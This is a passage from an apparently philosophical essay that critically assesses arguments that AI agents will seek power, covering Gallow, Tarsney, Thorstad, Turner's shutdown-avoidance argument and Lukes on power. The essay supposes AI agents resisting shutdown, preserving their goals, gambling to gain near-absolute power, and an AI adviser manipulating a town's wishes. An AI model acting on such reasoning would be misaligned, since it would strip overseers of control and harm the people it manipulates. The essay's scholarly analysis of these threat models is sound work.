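A defender of claims about power-seeking can reply that "power" has one meaning because it names a role. On this view, power is whatever enables an agent to achieve many different goals. Strength does this for a baboon, cash for a firm and permissions for a software agent. Fitness also names a role. Thick fur makes an Arctic fox fit, and antibiotic resistance makes a bacterium fit. The two traits are physically unrelated, but biologists can still say that fitter types tend to become more common.

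This removes the ambiguity, but it also limits what we can learn from the examples. Knowing that strength helps baboons doesn't tell us what will help an AI agent, just as knowing that thick fur helps foxes doesn't tell us what will help a bacterium. Biologists can at least count the descendants of both foxes and bacteria, but nobody has a similar count of success for baboons, firms and software.

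Gallow also argues, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without any downside, then it is useful by definition, so learning that it is useful is uninteresting. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, since they can't hurt and would help with some goals, but nobody expects advanced AI to hoard them. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith comes close to such a definition by describing power as useful "almost by definition".

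Gallow points out that if power instead means having more options, the claim that power is useful has some content but also exceptions. For example, an agent with more options than its neighbours may provoke resentment.

Tarsney answers that simple definitions can still have consequences worth knowing. On one of his definitions, a new position gives an agent more power if the agent can still produce every prospect it could before and can also shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. He proves that an agent that always chooses whatever has the best average result for its goals will run some risk to reach the more powerful position, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

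For example, suppose an agent's prospects are worth 0.6 to it now and would be worth 0.9 in the more powerful position, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It should try if its chance of success is above two thirds. Birthday candles don't meet this definition, because an agent with no use for them would risk nothing to get them.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to meeting the definition, but only with a good deal of idealization. This seems a good answer to Gallow. It is true by definition that power helps an agent, but we have to find out whether money gives an agent power. A million dollars would help most firms, but not a baboon or a software agent that can't spend it. Each field has to settle such questions for its own agents, so the definition doesn't make evidence about firms count as evidence about AI.

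Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis requires an account of what it means to promote, or help achieve, a goal. If anything that raises the chance of achieving a goal promotes it, then buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of buying a house.

### Is power a matter of values?

Some philosophers think that no neutral definition of power is possible. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes concepts that people will always disagree about, even though every side has respectable arguments. Gallie's examples include art, democracy and social justice. Gallie imagines a game like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team's supporters value speed and another's value accuracy, so they can't settle which team plays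 best.

The political theorist Steven Lukes applied this idea to power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Lukes argues that all talk of power starts from the thought that A affects B. But people affect each other constantly, so we have to decide which effects are significant. Lukes chose effects that go against B's interests, and deciding what those interests are involves a value judgement. In the 2005 edition, Lukes called this definition of power a mistake, because a powerful agent can also serve other people's interests. He kept it only as a definition of domination, which is one kind of power.

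Hannah Arendt, whom Lukes discusses, instead thought that power comes from people acting together, and that tyranny is therefore the least powerful form of government. A dictator who rules by fear has a lot of power according to Lukes and very little according to Arendt, even if the two theorists agree about everything the dictator does.

This view doesn't fit animals well. Gallie says that a contested concept must be used to credit someone with a valued achievement, and he suspects that no purely naturalistic concept meets all his conditions. A biologist who says that one baboon is a better fighter than another isn't praising the better fighter. Biologists do have to decide which effects matter, but they can do so by asking which ones affect fitness.

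Software is a less clear case. Calculating an agent's empowerment isn't praise either, but someone has to choose a sensor, and nothing equivalent to fitness guides that choice. Often the choice is just practical. For a warehouse robot, we would probably count which shelf it reaches and ignore the angle of its wheels.

Values matter much more when the question is whether AI has reduced people's power. Suppose an AI adviser gradually persuades a town to want a data centre that will raise its water bills. A researcher who looks for power only in open conflicts will find none. Lukes regards shaping what people want as the supreme exercise of power, but the adviser has exercised it here only if the data centre is against the residents' real interests. Two researchers could read the same conversations and disagree about whether it is. Lukes thinks evidence can support or refute claims about people's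 interests, so not every answer is equally good.

In *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, Haugaard (2010) argues that Lukes doesn't go far enough, and that power has many forms related in complex ways, like members of a family. If that also holds across the three fields, the argument from baboons and firms has another weakness. Firms may resemble baboons in one respect and AI agents in another, even if baboons and AI agents don't resemble each other.

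### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Thorstad's bank robbery was a case of something useful that an agent wouldn't pursue. To apply the point to AI, Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization:* some things, such as power, would make many different goals more likely to succeed.
- *Goal Pursuit:* many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

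Most people pursue money by working for a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Gallow adds that pursuing something has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and might well fail.

Goal Realization depends heavily on how we measure power, since fighting ability, markups and permissions may each help with different goals. Goal Pursuit depends mainly on what else the agent cares about, what it would have to give up to get the power and how likely the attempt is to fail. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a way to judge how much power over people would be too much, but that measure needn't apply to other animals, such as baboons.

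One well-known argument for Goal Pursuit does depend on measurement, because it counts the states an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In the example of the switched-off state and the hall with three rooms, a robot that is equally likely to prefer any of the four final states will avoid shutdown three times out of four.

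Thorstad asks what happens if we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the robot might count sheep. If twelve of the robot's fifteen possible states are in Dreamland, and it is equally likely to prefer any of the fifteen, it will go there four times out of five. We could then make robots safe just by offering them Dreamland. That seems too easy, probably because a sensible robot would treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. But this objection depends on what the robot cares about, and if that matters, the number of states alone can't show that the robot will avoid shutdown either.

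This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't affect the chess-playing robot's simpler reason to resist shutdown. How much weight a robot gives that reason depends on its other goals, which may include obeying the person at the switch.

Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". He calculates that agents with random desires are somewhat more likely to choose options that leave them more choices later. But someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, and very unlikely to say either. Tarsney notes that the probability needn't be high to matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Neither calculates the probability that a real system would seek power, given that its goals come from training rather than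 a random draw.

### Comparisons that don't need a common measure

We can still compare an agent with itself, rank some positions by the inclusion order, and make claims about particular means such as survival, energy or money. Each kind of claim is easy to overgeneralize.

| Basis of the claim | Valid | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One agent over time | On the same test, this agent's empowerment rose from 2 bits to 4. | It is now twice as powerful. |
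| Inclusion order | An agent that keeps all its options and gains one it can ignore has more power than before. | An agent with ten permissions has more power than one with five. |
| Survival | Permanent shutdown usually stops an agent from finishing its task. | Any agent with a task will resist shutdown. |
| Energy | Baboons, firms and AI agents all need energy to keep acting. | Baboons fight over food, so AI agents will fight over electricity. |
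| Money | Money helps an agent that can use it to buy what its goal requires. | Firms pursue money, so AI agents will too. |

If the outcomes the agent in the first row can bring about are final states whose rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, its POWER rises by only 18%, from 0.80 to 0.94.

The claim about inclusion assumes that other agents behave as before. The firm that gained the option to resell its factory lost its profit because its rival reacted. Comparing agents with different permissions is even harder, because five permissions that include spending money may matter more than ten that concern a calendar.

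Claims that name a particular means to an end, such as energy or survival, avoid much of the ambiguity in the word "power". A joule is the same for a baboon, a delivery firm and a data centre. Survival is less uniform. A baboon has to be alive to eat, but a firm may carry on under a new owner, and if a software agent is shut down, another copy may be able to finish its task.

Wanting more options isn't the same as wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it lives, it gets the same choice again. All else equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to many more choices. The inclusion order can't rank these two positions, because only the safe option guarantees survival and only playing allows further rounds.

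Philosophers also disagree about whether agents have reason to preserve their own goals, another means on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds that in simple cases, agents with random desires will usually preserve them, because an agent whose desires change may later choose something it doesn't want now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

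Once we name the means an agent needs, we hardly need the comparison with animals and firms. For example, we know that a software agent needs electricity because we know how computers work, and learning that baboons need food wouldn't make us more certain.

### Near-absolute power

Many positions can't be ranked by power, but Tarsney argues that this matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. We couldn't rank the employee with a veto against the one with a request. But an employee who can choose the city has more power than either, and will do at least as well as they would in either position, whatever they want.

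Near-absolute power is almost as good as absolute power. Suppose an employee picks a city and has a 95% chance of going there and a 2.5% chance of going to each of the other two. If a good city is worth 1 and a bad one 0, someone who dislikes only Oslo would get 0.975 on average, slightly less than the 1 they could get with a veto. Someone who likes only Paris would get 0.95, compared with 0.5 with the veto or 0.6 with the request. So we can predict that people would like this position while knowing much less about what they want.

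Whether an agent would try to gain such power still depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.9, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if they are worth 0.2, any chance above 20% is enough. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power will predict much less about AI agents if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power carries great risks.

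Absolute power for one agent also does not always mean less power for others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. That would change if two of them wanted different toppings and neither would give way.
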